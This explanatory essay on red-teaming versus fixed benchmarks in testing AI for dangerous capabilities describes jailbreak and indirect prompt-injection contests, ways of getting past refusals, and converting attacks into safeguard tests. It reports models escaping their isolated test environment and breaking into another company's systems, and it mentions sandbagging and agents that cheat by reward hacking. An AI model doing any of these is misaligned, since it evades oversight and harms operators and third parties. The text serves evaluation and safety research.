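# Open-Ended Red-Teaming and Fixed Benchmarks in Testing AI for Dangerous Capabilities

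## What do red-teaming and benchmarks each test?

Developers of the most capable AI models, and some governments, test those models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help cause severe, large-scale harm. Most of this work concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that can carry out AI research on their own. Testers mainly use red-teaming and benchmarks. In red-teaming, people or other AI models probe a model, often acting as an attacker, and choose each step based on the last. With a benchmark, testers give every model the same tasks and score the answers by the same rule. Most large developers use both methods, but they disagree about which should come first and what should happen when the results conflict.

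### What the results decide

Dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to inform decisions about whether to release a model, what safeguards to put around it, and whether to continue training it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review advised by experts from more than 30 countries and organisations, notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests.

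OpenAI faced all three decisions in the summer of 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development for models with "Critical" capability. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classified three new models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and the company launched them with corresponding safeguards. In August, after internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a stronger model still in development, had Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

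OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It did so because of the evidence on Astra and because models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach the Critical level.

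A high score on a hard test does not by itself show that a model has a dangerous capability. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno points out that a skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Musheno pictures each actor on a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, expertise, materials, or staff. A model may add a few more. It can explain how uranium enrichment works, but it cannot supply the centrifuges, so the explanation does little to help someone who has none. The same model can therefore pose a serious risk when one actor uses it and a minor risk when another does, and testers who have not specified which actor they have in mind will have trouble interpreting any score.

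### The terms, with a harmless example

A threat model describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help.

Suppose a school worries that a chatbot will let pupils cheat on take-home French essays. Its threat model might describe a second-year pupil handing in an essay that the teacher accepts as the pupil's own. To do this, the pupil has to understand the question, write the essay, make it look like second-year work, and perhaps answer a question about it in class. The chatbot could help with every step except the last.

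Now the school asks a teacher to spend an afternoon finding out what trouble the chatbot might cause. The first essay she requests is far too good to pass as a pupil's, so she asks for the mistakes a second-year pupil would make, and gets them. She then pastes in a pupil's old homework and asks for more in the same style. The imitation is so good that she tries other documents, and finds that the chatbot also writes a convincing sick note from a parent. This is open-ended red-teaming, and it has found a problem that nobody anticipated and that is not in the threat model. If the school had told her to look only into essays but left the approach to her, she would have been doing targeted red-teaming, which is adaptive probing for one harm named in advance.

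A colleague instead uses a benchmark. He takes fifty questions from past papers, puts each to the chatbot in the same words, and marks the answers out of 20 by the examination board's scheme. Next year he can give a new chatbot the same test and compare their scores.

The chatbot averages 11. He then gives it a dictionary and keeps the best of three attempts at each question, and the average rises to 15. Only the elicitation has changed, meaning the effort that testers make to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, training or computing time.

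Finally, suppose the supplier has set the school's copy of the model to refuse to do homework. The teacher checks whether it will write the essay anyway by telling it that she is preparing a sample answer for a class. This is a safeguard test, which measures whether a model's protections hold rather than what the model can do.

### The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy

The most convenient classification of real tests is the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. It sorts them by method and by objective. The methods are benchmarks, red-teaming, and controlled trials, in which some people work with a model and others without it.

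The Forum's categories based on objective include maximal capability evaluations, which measure the upper limit of what a model can do. Developers usually run them after training a model to follow instructions and before adding safeguards, and they may use every available means, including further training. The Forum advises them to assume a realistic attacker, such as someone who has stolen a model but lacks the computing power or data to retrain it much, rather than one with unlimited resources. Safeguard evaluations come after the protections are in place, and again whenever the developer changes the model or adds a tool. They rely mostly on clever prompting. In some, testers look for a general trick that gets past every protection. In others, they check a single field, such as whether the protections keep a model from giving out hazardous biological information.

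The remaining objective is to measure uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with their other resources. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that current testing relies too much on static benchmarks and red-teaming, and that uplift should be a core measure.

Red-teaming is the one category here without a clear boundary. The Frontier Model Forum classes it as a method, but also says that it usually differs from capability evaluation in how adversarial it is. In its companion brief on biology, the Forum adds that red-teaming puts more emphasis than benchmarks do on whether existing safeguards withstand attack. So when a company reports that it has red-teamed a model, it may mean that experts looked for unknown abilities, or that they tried to get past the model's refusals. If the teacher fails to get an essay out of the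 school's copy of the chatbot, she has a clean result, meaning that the test found no dangerous output or ability. But she does not know whether the chatbot is unable to write the essay or is refusing to.

Developers remove refusals so that they don't hide what a model can do. OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the company's best software for letting the model use tools and work in steps. The company still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may find better techniques after release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice, describes similar "low-refusal" models and recommends a margin for later improvements in technique. It also recommends checking whether a low score reflects a refusal, or a model underperforming on purpose, before treating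 it as a lack of ability.

### Three contrasts that come apart

Red-teaming tends to be open-ended, qualitative and done by humans, while benchmarks tend to be fixed, numeric and automated. These traits don't define the two methods, because the three contrasts are independent of one another. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people grade some benchmarks by hand and that some companies automate their red-teaming. The table gives a few of the possible combinations.

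| Test | Tasks | Result | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam with an answer key | Fixed | A score | Software |
| Exam with long answers that experts mark | Fixed | Expert judgement, written down as marks | People |
| A biologist questioning a model for a week | Open | A written account | A person |
| Automated red team | Open | A success rate | Another model |
| Public contest to get past a model's safeguards | Open | A count of successful attacks | People |

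Open-ended red-teaming can produce numerical results, and automated red-teaming is the clearest example. One model attacks another, uses the answer to change its approach and tries again, perhaps thousands of times, and the result is a percentage. Human exploration can produce large numbers too. Bengio and colleagues cite a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from members of the public. Fixed benchmarks can also depend on human judgment. In an expert-marked exam, every model gets the same questions, but the score depends on whether a specialist thinks an answer would have worked in a laboratory, and two specialists may differ.

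Red-teaming is not always open-ended. A red team may be a group of domain experts assigned a single subject, or it may be free to look for new kinds of risk. Bengio and colleagues use the term for both.

Each contrast has its own advantages, and people tend to credit them to the wrong one. Automation makes testing faster, and fixing the tasks makes it repeatable and allows fair comparison. Suppose an automated red team breaks through one model's protections in 30 of 1,000 attempts and another's in 60. Because it adapts as it goes, it will have tried different things on each, so the gap reflects the attacker's skill and luck as well as the two models. The results therefore aren't comparable in the way that two scores on the same fifty questions are. Leaving the tasks open lets testers adapt to the system at hand and gives them a chance to find something that nobody had listed. Bengio and colleagues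 count this freedom to adapt as a key advantage of red-teaming over benchmarks. In principle an automated red team has it too, but only within whatever its designers have taught it to recognise as a success.

In deciding which method to use first, the most important difference is whether the tasks are open-ended or fixed in advance. Someone who says "we should start with numbers" may mean that testers should fix the tasks in advance, or only that they should count things, which an open-ended red team can also do.

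### Capability thresholds and cut-off scores

"Threshold" can mean two different things. A capability threshold describes in words the ability that would call for new safeguards or a halt. A cut-off score is the numerical test result that testers treat as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold.

Besides capability thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists thresholds based on a quantified level of unacceptable risk, the computing power used in training, or a scenario with an intolerable outcome. For biology, developers use capability thresholds most often, largely because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and are a better guide to risk than computing power. The Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that a description of what a model can do may leave out how people will use it after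 release.

OpenAI's rules on biology show how test scores can stand in for a threshold defined in words. The High threshold in OpenAI's framework describes a model that could give a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Nobody can test that directly, so the company runs automated tests of related knowledge and skills. For each test, it decides beforehand what score would indicate that the model may have reached the threshold, and it calls these cut-off scores "indicative thresholds".

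Developers commonly base the cut-off score on the performance of human experts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may reason that if a novice with a model still does well below expert level on the key technical tasks, a bottleneck on the path to harm is still in place. This conclusion requires that the tasks represent the bottleneck, that the elicitation is about as good as what a real adversary would manage, and that the danger becomes unacceptable only as people approach expert level. The Forum states this last assumption openly. If a half-competent novice is already dangerous enough, a model can score below the cut-off and still be past the capability threshold.

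The school would have the same problem. Its capability threshold might be "can write an essay that a teacher would accept as a second-year pupil's own work", with 14 out of 20 on the past papers as the cut-off score. But the examination board gives marks for good French. A chatbot that scores 19 on every question may be useless to a cheat, because the teacher would see at once that the pupil hadn't written the essay, while one that scores 12 with plausible mistakes is what the pupil needs. Running the test more carefully wouldn't fix this, because the marking is sound and the error is in using the cut-off score to judge whether a chatbot meets the threshold.

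Not every company keeps the two apart. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of companies' published policies, found capability thresholds in nine of them and singled out those of xAI and Magic, another AI developer, for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues describe xAI's thresholds as scores on public benchmarks. Outsiders can easily check such a rule, but it leaves less room to say that a model's score overstates or understates its ability.

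### Three orders

Testers can put the pieces together in at least three ways.

In the explore-first order, testers begin with open-ended red-teaming and turn what they find into measurements. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from other high-risk industries, proposes that developers first identify risks through a literature review, open-ended red-teaming and modelling of how harm could come about, and only then analyse those risks with quantitative metrics and defined thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum similarly sees red-teaming as a way to find and rank potential risks, and more systematic measurement as a way to establish how common they are and whether the safeguards work.

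The screen-first order begins with benchmarks and saves the expensive work for models that score high. The Frontier Model Forum describes three stages. Testers first compare a new model with older ones, mostly on automated benchmarks, which takes days. If the model scores consistently lower than one the developer has already judged safe to release without safeguards, they can usually stop. If not, they test whether the model could remove particular bottlenecks, for example by getting a novice through laboratory procedures. This often involves expert red-teaming and takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. If no bottleneck seems to remain, they may simulate a large part of the whole scenario, using safe substitutes for anything hazardous, and compare people who have the model with people who don't. The Forum presents this sequence as a conceptual framework and says the stages often run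 in parallel or repeat in practice.

In the threshold-first order, developers write down the capability that would worry them and then choose or build tests for it, relying heavily on a threat model. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that mapping the possible paths to harm lets a company design evaluations aimed at particular points on those paths. Most of the large developers' published rules follow this order on paper.

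In the French essay example, a school that explores first learns that the chatbot can forge sick notes and can then measure how well it does so. But exploring takes a teacher's afternoon for every new chatbot, and another teacher might have found something else, or nothing. If the school screens first, no teacher explores a chatbot that scores 8 out of 20 on the past papers, and the sick notes go unnoticed. A school that sets its threshold first will probably set it for essays and so miss the sick notes. However, setting it first also prevents a head teacher who has already paid for the chatbot from seeing an average of 15 and then claiming the limit was 16.

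Exploring before measuring and measuring before exploring can overlap. A developer can describe a capability threshold in words, explore freely to find out what reaching it would look like, and then set a cut-off score. The threat model behind the threshold may well come from earlier red-teaming. Frontier Model Forum calls threat modelling an iterative process, which describes this work better than a fixed sequence in either direction.

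No camp wants to drop either method. Bengio and colleagues found that many companies' safety frameworks describe a similar mix of threat modelling, red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluation, but differ in how they define their thresholds, how often they test, and how much margin they leave. Individual publications combine the methods less often. Of the 18 public documents on biological testing that the Frontier Model Forum lists for 2023 and 2024, only three report both a benchmark and red-teaming. That figure somewhat understates the overlap, because several of the 18 are papers that only introduce a benchmark.

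People disagree about whether someone should explore a model freely before others settle which harms to test for and which numbers to use, and about what a company should do when the scores are low but an expert is worried, or the reverse. Under OpenAI's rules, if the automated tests stay under their indicative thresholds, the company's safety advisory group may conclude that a model lacks High capability and ask for nothing more. The group may also call for a "deep dive", which can include expert red-teaming, and it is supposed to base its decision on all the available evidence. The company can therefore use both methods across its models but only one on a given model.

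## How do experts' findings become a numeric test?

When experts finish probing a model, they have transcripts and opinions. To check its next model for the same problem, a developer needs fixed questions and a rule for marking the answers. Turning the findings into such a test takes about six steps. Experts write a threat model, probe ad hoc, and standardise the probes that worked. A language model then writes many variants of those probes, the developer sets a scoring rule, and software runs the test.

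### Early accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tried this on biology first. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. The work began with threat models, which set out what information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent a model's answers must be before they become dangerous. A threshold for accuracy is already close to a scoring rule. If causing harm takes many correct pieces of information in a row, one alarming paragraph is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

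The experts then learned to converse with the model and get past its refusals, using a secure interface without the monitoring on Anthropic's public products. The model gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers infrequently in most of the areas they studied, but more often in others. Anthropic built quantitative evaluations of the model's capabilities. It kept the details of its findings private because they were sensitive. At the end of the project, it had more experiments to run than at the start.

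A year later, Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) described the general procedure, in which a language model writes "hundreds or thousands of variations" of the inputs that experts have refined. Anthropic had already used it for national security risks and election integrity. The company did not explain who checks the variations or how it marks the answers.

According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), red teamers usually record their findings in a set format, which may include the prompt, the output, a category and a level of risk. Staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the output and, if so, whether the output breaks it. If no policy applies, they have to consider writing one or changing how the model should behave. A finding that worries an expert may therefore never become a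 test item, because the company doesn't regard it as a fault.

Open-ended red-teaming of the image generator DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in its protections, including those against misleading and sexually explicit images. OpenAI had its language model GPT-4 write more prompts like the red teamers'. It then used GPT-4 as a classifier to check whether the system had refused or sufficiently rewritten each forbidden request before generating an image.

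Other tests were based only on the idea behind a finding. Red teamers noticed that GPT-4 could read and write Base64, a common way of encoding data as ordinary characters. In response, OpenAI created new evaluations in which one model encrypts or compresses a text and another tries to recover it. Such a test takes more design work than producing many versions of a prompt, but it depends less on the red teamer's original wording.

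### A worked example

The teacher in the French essay example found that the school's chatbot can forge a sick note from a parent. Suppose the school wants to measure this ability so that it can compare chatbots before buying one.

She enlists the school secretary, who has read sick notes for twenty years. In their threat model, a pupil who wants a day off hands in a printed note, and the office accepts it as the parent's. The chatbot can write the text of the note but can't provide the signature.

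Testers also use real threat models to choose which step to measure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, offers sample wording about a small group of novices with modest resources. The sample is based on the assumption that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for them, so the thing to test is expert advice on technique. If that assumption is wrong, even a well-made test will measure the wrong step.

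The teacher and the secretary make 40 attempts in an afternoon, and the secretary would have accepted 12 of the resulting notes. For five of those 12, the teacher had pasted in an earlier note from the same parent. For four she had asked for a short note about a minor illness, and for three she had claimed to be the parent. She turns these approaches into three templates, with blanks for the child's name, the illness and the dates.

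A language model fills in the blanks and rewords the requests, producing 400 variants of each template. The teacher throws out 200 of the 1,200 variants because they repeat others or are no longer requests for a sick note. Of the remaining 1,000 items, 400 use the pasted note.

They base the scoring rule on the secretary's reasons for accepting a note: the illness is believable, the dates are right, the writing sounds like an adult's, and the parent doesn't explain too much. A second language model checks each answer against these four points, and the forgery succeeds only if it meets them all. To test this grader, the secretary marks 100 answers herself, and the grader's marks match hers on 82. The grader is too strict about length, so the teacher rewrites that part of the rule. On a fresh 100 answers, the marks match on 93.

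OpenAI did much the same for biology. For a test described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wrote questions and detailed marking guides with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous biological agents in national security work. A language model marked the answers. OpenAI compared the model's marks with a biosecurity expert's judgement and used the comparison to adjust both the guides and the grading model.

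Finally, the school automates the test, which now takes minutes and can run every week. Its current chatbot succeeds on 620 of the 1,000 items, or 62%, and a rival on 310. Repeating the test is useful because an online system can change without notice. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its test change from day to day, and cites this as evidence that developers keep modifying their safeguards.

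The school should record refusals separately, since the 62% counts them as failures along with clumsy notes.

A numeric test also needs a cut-off for what score is too high. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets the cut-off for troubleshooting biological laboratory procedures at 41.3%, the average of human experts' baselines on two existing tests. The figure is precise because it is an average, but choosing expert performance as the danger line remains a judgement. The paper also acknowledges that multiple-choice questions are a poor model of threats in which nobody supplies the options.

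### What these programmes do now

Models have taken over more of the steps since 2024. *Biorisk-gym*, a proposal for automated biosecurity testing, describes an open-source framework that Anthropic released in December 2025. A researcher specifies a behaviour to look for, and the framework invents scenarios and characters, holds conversations with the model under test, and has another model score the transcripts. Nobody has to probe the model by hand first, so the test can start from a researcher's guess about what might go wrong instead of an expert's finding.

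Outside testers also probe developers' models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. In its private contests for developers, vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes work on models without safeguards. Gray Swan also runs public contests, and in October 2026 it opened one with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

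The public contests supply attacks for Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which in early December 2026 listed 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. The company's researchers write the benchmarks and run new models on them. Its November contest drew 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages. Of these people, 1,179 broke through a model's protections, for a total of 157,308 successful attacks.

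Two earlier Gray Swan contests show how attacks become test items. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a contest in March and April 2025 in which contestants attacked AI agents, which are models that use tools and act for a user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later contest, in which contestants hid instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page.

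| | Agent contest, spring 2025 | Hidden-instruction contest |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Most attacks kept per scenario and model | 5 | 9 |
| Items in the finished benchmark | 4,700 | 2,679 |

The limit on attacks per scenario and model keeps attacks on the easiest targets from filling the benchmark. For the spring contest, the organisers also applied a stricter automated judge before choosing the attacks.

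In most scenarios of the later contest, software checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action, and a language model rated from 0 to 10 how well the agent's reply met criteria such as hiding the attack. To succeed, an attack had to score above 7 on every criterion. Dziemian and colleagues chose 7 from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. The success rates therefore depend partly on the organisers' judgement, much as the school's depend on the secretary's four points.

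The organisers of both contests wrote the scenarios and decided in advance what would count as harm, so the contestants were doing targeted red-teaming. Their attacks became safeguard tests.

The tracker's chemical and biological scores also come from safeguard tests. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for chemical misuse and a 2.9% chance for biological misuse. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon are 5.7% and 6.2%.

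### What the conversion loses

After the teacher has corrected the grader, the grader still disagrees with the secretary on seven notes in 100. When pressed about one of them, the secretary says only that no mother would write it. She may well be right, but the rule doesn't cover this, so the forgery counts as a success. Developers can add a fifth or sixth point, but experts often recognise a good answer without being able to list everything that makes it good. Ahmad and colleagues expect judging to get harder, since people will need more knowledge to assess the risk of what more capable models produce. A marking guide also preserves the judgement of experts who had seen only the models available at the time.

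Standardising a test can also remove the follow-up questions a human tester would ask after getting a partial answer. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), human testers working over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated, single-turn attacks had reportedly beaten at single-digit rates. The gap doesn't measure human skill alone, because the human testers also had more freedom than the automated attacks. But it is large enough that a low attack success rate on single prompts is weak evidence about what a persistent person could do. Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests now include attacks over several turns.

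Another problem is that some details of a test can't be published safely. The school can announce that its chatbot scored 62%, but if it publishes the templates, pupils will use them. If it withholds them, outsiders have to take the quality of the questions on trust. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), which tested five AI systems on biosafety, withheld its exact prompts for safety reasons. Three of the five systems had helped to draft those prompts, which might have made the test easier or harder for them than for the other two. Readers can't check whether it did without seeing the prompts.

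Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software without most of the attacks, but gave the full data to the British and American government institutes that test AI. This lets someone outside the company check the items, though the public still can't. Secrecy also helps keep test items out of models' training data, which is part of why Gray Swan keeps its items private.

The largest loss is any failure the experts did not find. Suppose the chatbot can also phone the school office and convincingly imitate a parent. Neither the teacher nor the secretary thought to try this. All 1,000 items ask for written notes, so the score could fall to zero while pupils kept using the chatbot's phone calls to get days off.

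### Why a thousand variants do not cover a thousand failures

Suppose 300 of the chatbot's 620 successful forgeries came from the template with the pasted note, and the supplier then trains the chatbot to refuse any request that contains an earlier note. All 300 successes disappear, and the score drops from 62% to 32%, even though the supplier has fixed only one problem. The test's 1,000 items use only three approaches, and items that share an approach tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by treating a set of similar items as a smaller number of independent ones.

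Variants are still useful because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a single success may be luck. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Four hundred variants show how reliably the pasted note works and whether its wording matters, but not whether the telephone would work.

The contest data contain the same kind of repetition. A language model labelled the submissions with more than 150,000 strategy descriptions, which the researchers reduced to nearly 1,000 groups and finally to 27 strategies. One contestant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These count as 63 successes, though they all came from one idea. But that idea worked widely, so a benchmark with few approaches can still expose a weakness in many settings.

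Test designers can avoid mistaking repetition for breadth by writing more scenarios and counting repeats separately. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and each variant runs five times. The reported result is the average across the 25 scenarios, so running each variant fifty times would make the result steadier without making the test look broader.

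Machines could in principle look for new approaches as well as new wordings. *GreyZone* (2026) tested four automated red-teaming services on 46 attack scenarios in ten applications. Together the services covered 18, so a developer relying on them alone would have missed 28 scenarios that the researchers already knew about.

### The defence that the process is a loop

Defenders of the conversion reply that it should be repeated. In 2024, Anthropic described red-teaming as part of a cycle in which a developer assesses a model, adds protections, and tests whether they work. New probing then updates the fixed test. At the school, the teacher and the secretary would spend another afternoon with the chatbot each term. Eventually one of them might think of the telephone, and the test would get a fourth template.

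The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security tests must keep changing because attackers do. It plans to use the contest data to improve its own measurements. Dziemian and colleagues intend to hold new contests and update their benchmark every quarter. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) argues that fixed tests with predefined behaviours and attacks that don't adapt create a false sense of security. Zou is an author of the later contest paper and has a stake in contests, but the contest's results support his claim.

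Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break. Only 2.5% of the finished benchmark's attacks worked on it, yet contestants who could adapt their attacks had broken it in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Most of the benchmark's attacks were collected against weaker models, and those rarely worked on stronger ones. None of the attacks collected against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, while the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. A developer that wants its test to stay hard therefore has to keep probing its strongest models and adding the attacks that work.

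The loop keeps attacks up to date, but it is less effective at uncovering failures that nobody has found, because that depends on what the new testers are allowed to look for. If each contest has a list of forbidden actions, the attacks will improve every quarter, but the list will grow only when the organisers think of something to add. The teacher found the sick note because she was free to test more than essays. Different testers will also find different things, so another afternoon with the same two people may add little.

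Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to red-team the leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Ahmad and colleagues add that human red-teaming is too expensive for some smaller organisations, which is a large part of their case for turning the results into automated tests. The expense also limits how often anyone can repeat the cycle of red-teaming and building tests from the results.

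Refreshing a test also changes what its score means. If the school adds 400 telephone items and next year's chatbot scores 45%, the school can't tell whether the chatbot has improved on this year's 62%, because the new items may be harder. The school can run the original 1,000 items alongside the new ones and report a separate score for each set, until the old items become too easy or too familiar to be useful.

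## Why explore before setting numbers?

Writing a fixed test means deciding which failures to look for, which tasks would reveal them, and what score would be worrying. People who favour exploring first think nobody can decide these things well for a new model until experts have spent time with it. They argue that a fixed test misses failures nobody thought to include, and that a cut-off score means little until someone knows which tasks separate harmless from dangerous ability. They add that setting numbers early draws attention and training towards whatever is measured, and that models gain new abilities before anyone knows how to test for them. All four claims face serious objections, some of which partly succeed.

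### Failures that nobody thought to include

Ahmad and colleagues report that when red teamers tested spoken conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. A speech benchmark would probably have scored whether the model understood the question and answered it correctly, so an answer in the user's voice could have earned full marks.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives an example closer to mass harm. Once models can read very long documents, a user can supply knowledge about biological weapons that a model didn't learn in training. A developer who assumed that the model could help only through what it learned in training would overlook this risk, and a closed-book exam would miss it however many questions it had.

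One alternative to exploring first is to make the fixed test very broad. BIG-bench, a public collection of 204 tests, has more than 450 contributors and so drew on far more people's ideas than most red teams can. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that the company tried BIG-bench once and dropped it because installing it took significant engineering, some of the tests had bugs, and working out which of the 204 mattered would have been a substantial research project. Even without these problems, the contributors would have had to guess what to ask before they saw the model.

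Red teamers have blind spots too. Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving them threat models and starting hypotheses, and some companies confine them to a list of problems to look for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one company 10% for internal open-ended red-teaming because its testers looked only for problems in predetermined categories. But a tester who starts with a hypothesis can drop it after getting a strange answer and investigate the answer instead, as the teacher did when she moved from essays to sick notes. The premise therefore supports red-teaming with a loose brief, but not red-teaming from a list.

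### Cut-off scores without a reason

Anthropic once thought it had made progress against social bias in its models because some of them scored 0 on BBQ, a benchmark that rates bias from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Then one of the benchmark's developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out that they weren't.

The company also reported in its 2023 post that trivial formatting changes, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A), could change accuracy on a popular multiple-choice exam by about 5%. If two models score within that margin of each other, a cut-off between their scores may separate them only because of formatting.

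Experts can give a cut-off score a meaning without testing the model, though. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests asking a panel of them, for example, which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to perform to make a criminal group 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into one of America's largest companies. The tasks they choose become a benchmark, and a model that passes is one the experts would expect to raise the risk by that much. On this view, testers need a good threat model before they set numbers, but they can leave open-ended probing until later.

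This is right about threat models, but a threat model contains guesses about how an AI model would help, and experts who have never worked with that model may guess badly. A panel that overlooked long documents would have picked questions about knowledge and carefully set a cut-off on the wrong test. The link between scores and harm is also weak. The same framework describes such links as challenging to establish with current methods, and labels its own example, a score of 60% on a cybersecurity benchmark, as fictional.

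*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now and erring on the side of safety where data are scarce. A rough number can work well as an alarm, since a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. But it is a poor reason to skip closer testing, because a chatbot that does badly on past exam papers may still forge sick notes.

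### What early numbers do to attention and training

In *Position*, a critique of machine learning experiments, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) repeat an older complaint that empirical studies have become challenges to be "won" instead of ways to understand anything. They also cite a comparison of statistical methods in which almost any method could get almost any rank, depending on the choice of datasets, measures and averaging. Researchers who want to come first can therefore look for a set-up that ranks their method first.

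With dangerous capabilities the incentive is reversed, since a developer usually wants its model to score below the cut-off. It can lower the score by making the model less dangerous, but also by training it to fail the particular test items or by putting less effort into elicitation. Once a company has promised to report a score on biology questions, it also needs someone to keep the test running, and that person may be a biologist who would otherwise have been exploring. Raman and colleagues worry about a similar effect across whole fields of risk, with thresholds for advanced misuse drawing effort away from harms that current models already cause.

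This premise has the weakest evidence of the four. Herrmann and colleagues write about researchers comparing methods rather than testing for danger, and Raman and colleagues warn of the effect but don't measure it.

Publishing a score is also meant to influence what people do. If a published score of 62% embarrasses the supplier into stopping the forged notes, the school's test has achieved its purpose. A vivid story from a red team can also influence what people pay attention to, perhaps with less justification. Early scores do harm mainly when they measure the wrong thing. This mistake is more likely before anyone has explored, and it is awkward to correct because a company that replaces its test can no longer compare new models with older ones.

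### New abilities and old tests

Ahmad and colleagues find outside testers particularly valuable when a system is so new that nobody knows what an ideal benchmark would measure. Developing a benchmark can also be slow. BBQ, for example, took eight people six months to build, about two person-years of work, and one of Anthropic's best engineers then needed a week to implement it. A developer that waits for a good test of a new ability may release the model before the test is ready.

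Models can shorten the delay. In 2023, Anthropic's models could already write multiple-choice tests in minutes, although people still had to check them. But writing questions faster doesn't help developers decide what to ask. An AI system could probe the new model and write questions about whatever it found. This might work well, but the developer would still be exploring first.

A better objection is that many dangerous abilities are stronger versions of old ones. A model that writes better code will probably find more security flaws, and existing tests can track the improvement until they become too easy. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests using scaling laws, which predict performance from things like computing power, to estimate before training which cut-offs a model is likely to cross. This only works for abilities that somebody already measures. The premise is therefore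 stronger for new kinds of ability, such as speech or tool use, than for steady progress in a familiar one.

### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Statisticians faced a similar choice decades ago. Someone who tests twenty false hypotheses, accepting a 5% chance of error on each, should expect to "confirm" one of them by luck. From the late 1940s, statisticians developed corrections for this, but these require listing the hypotheses in advance. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) recounts how John Tukey, a leader of that work, saw that scientists often can't plan what they will think of later. He coined the term "exploratory data analysis" for searching data without such a plan. Scientists were not to rely on the results until later studies had confirmed them.

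Tukey wrote in *We need both exploratory and confirmatory* (1980) that finding the question is often more important than finding the answer. In *Exploratory Data Analysis*, lectures he wrote in 1993, he added that a true confirmation needs data collected after the question is formulated, and that formulating the question often depends on exploring earlier data.

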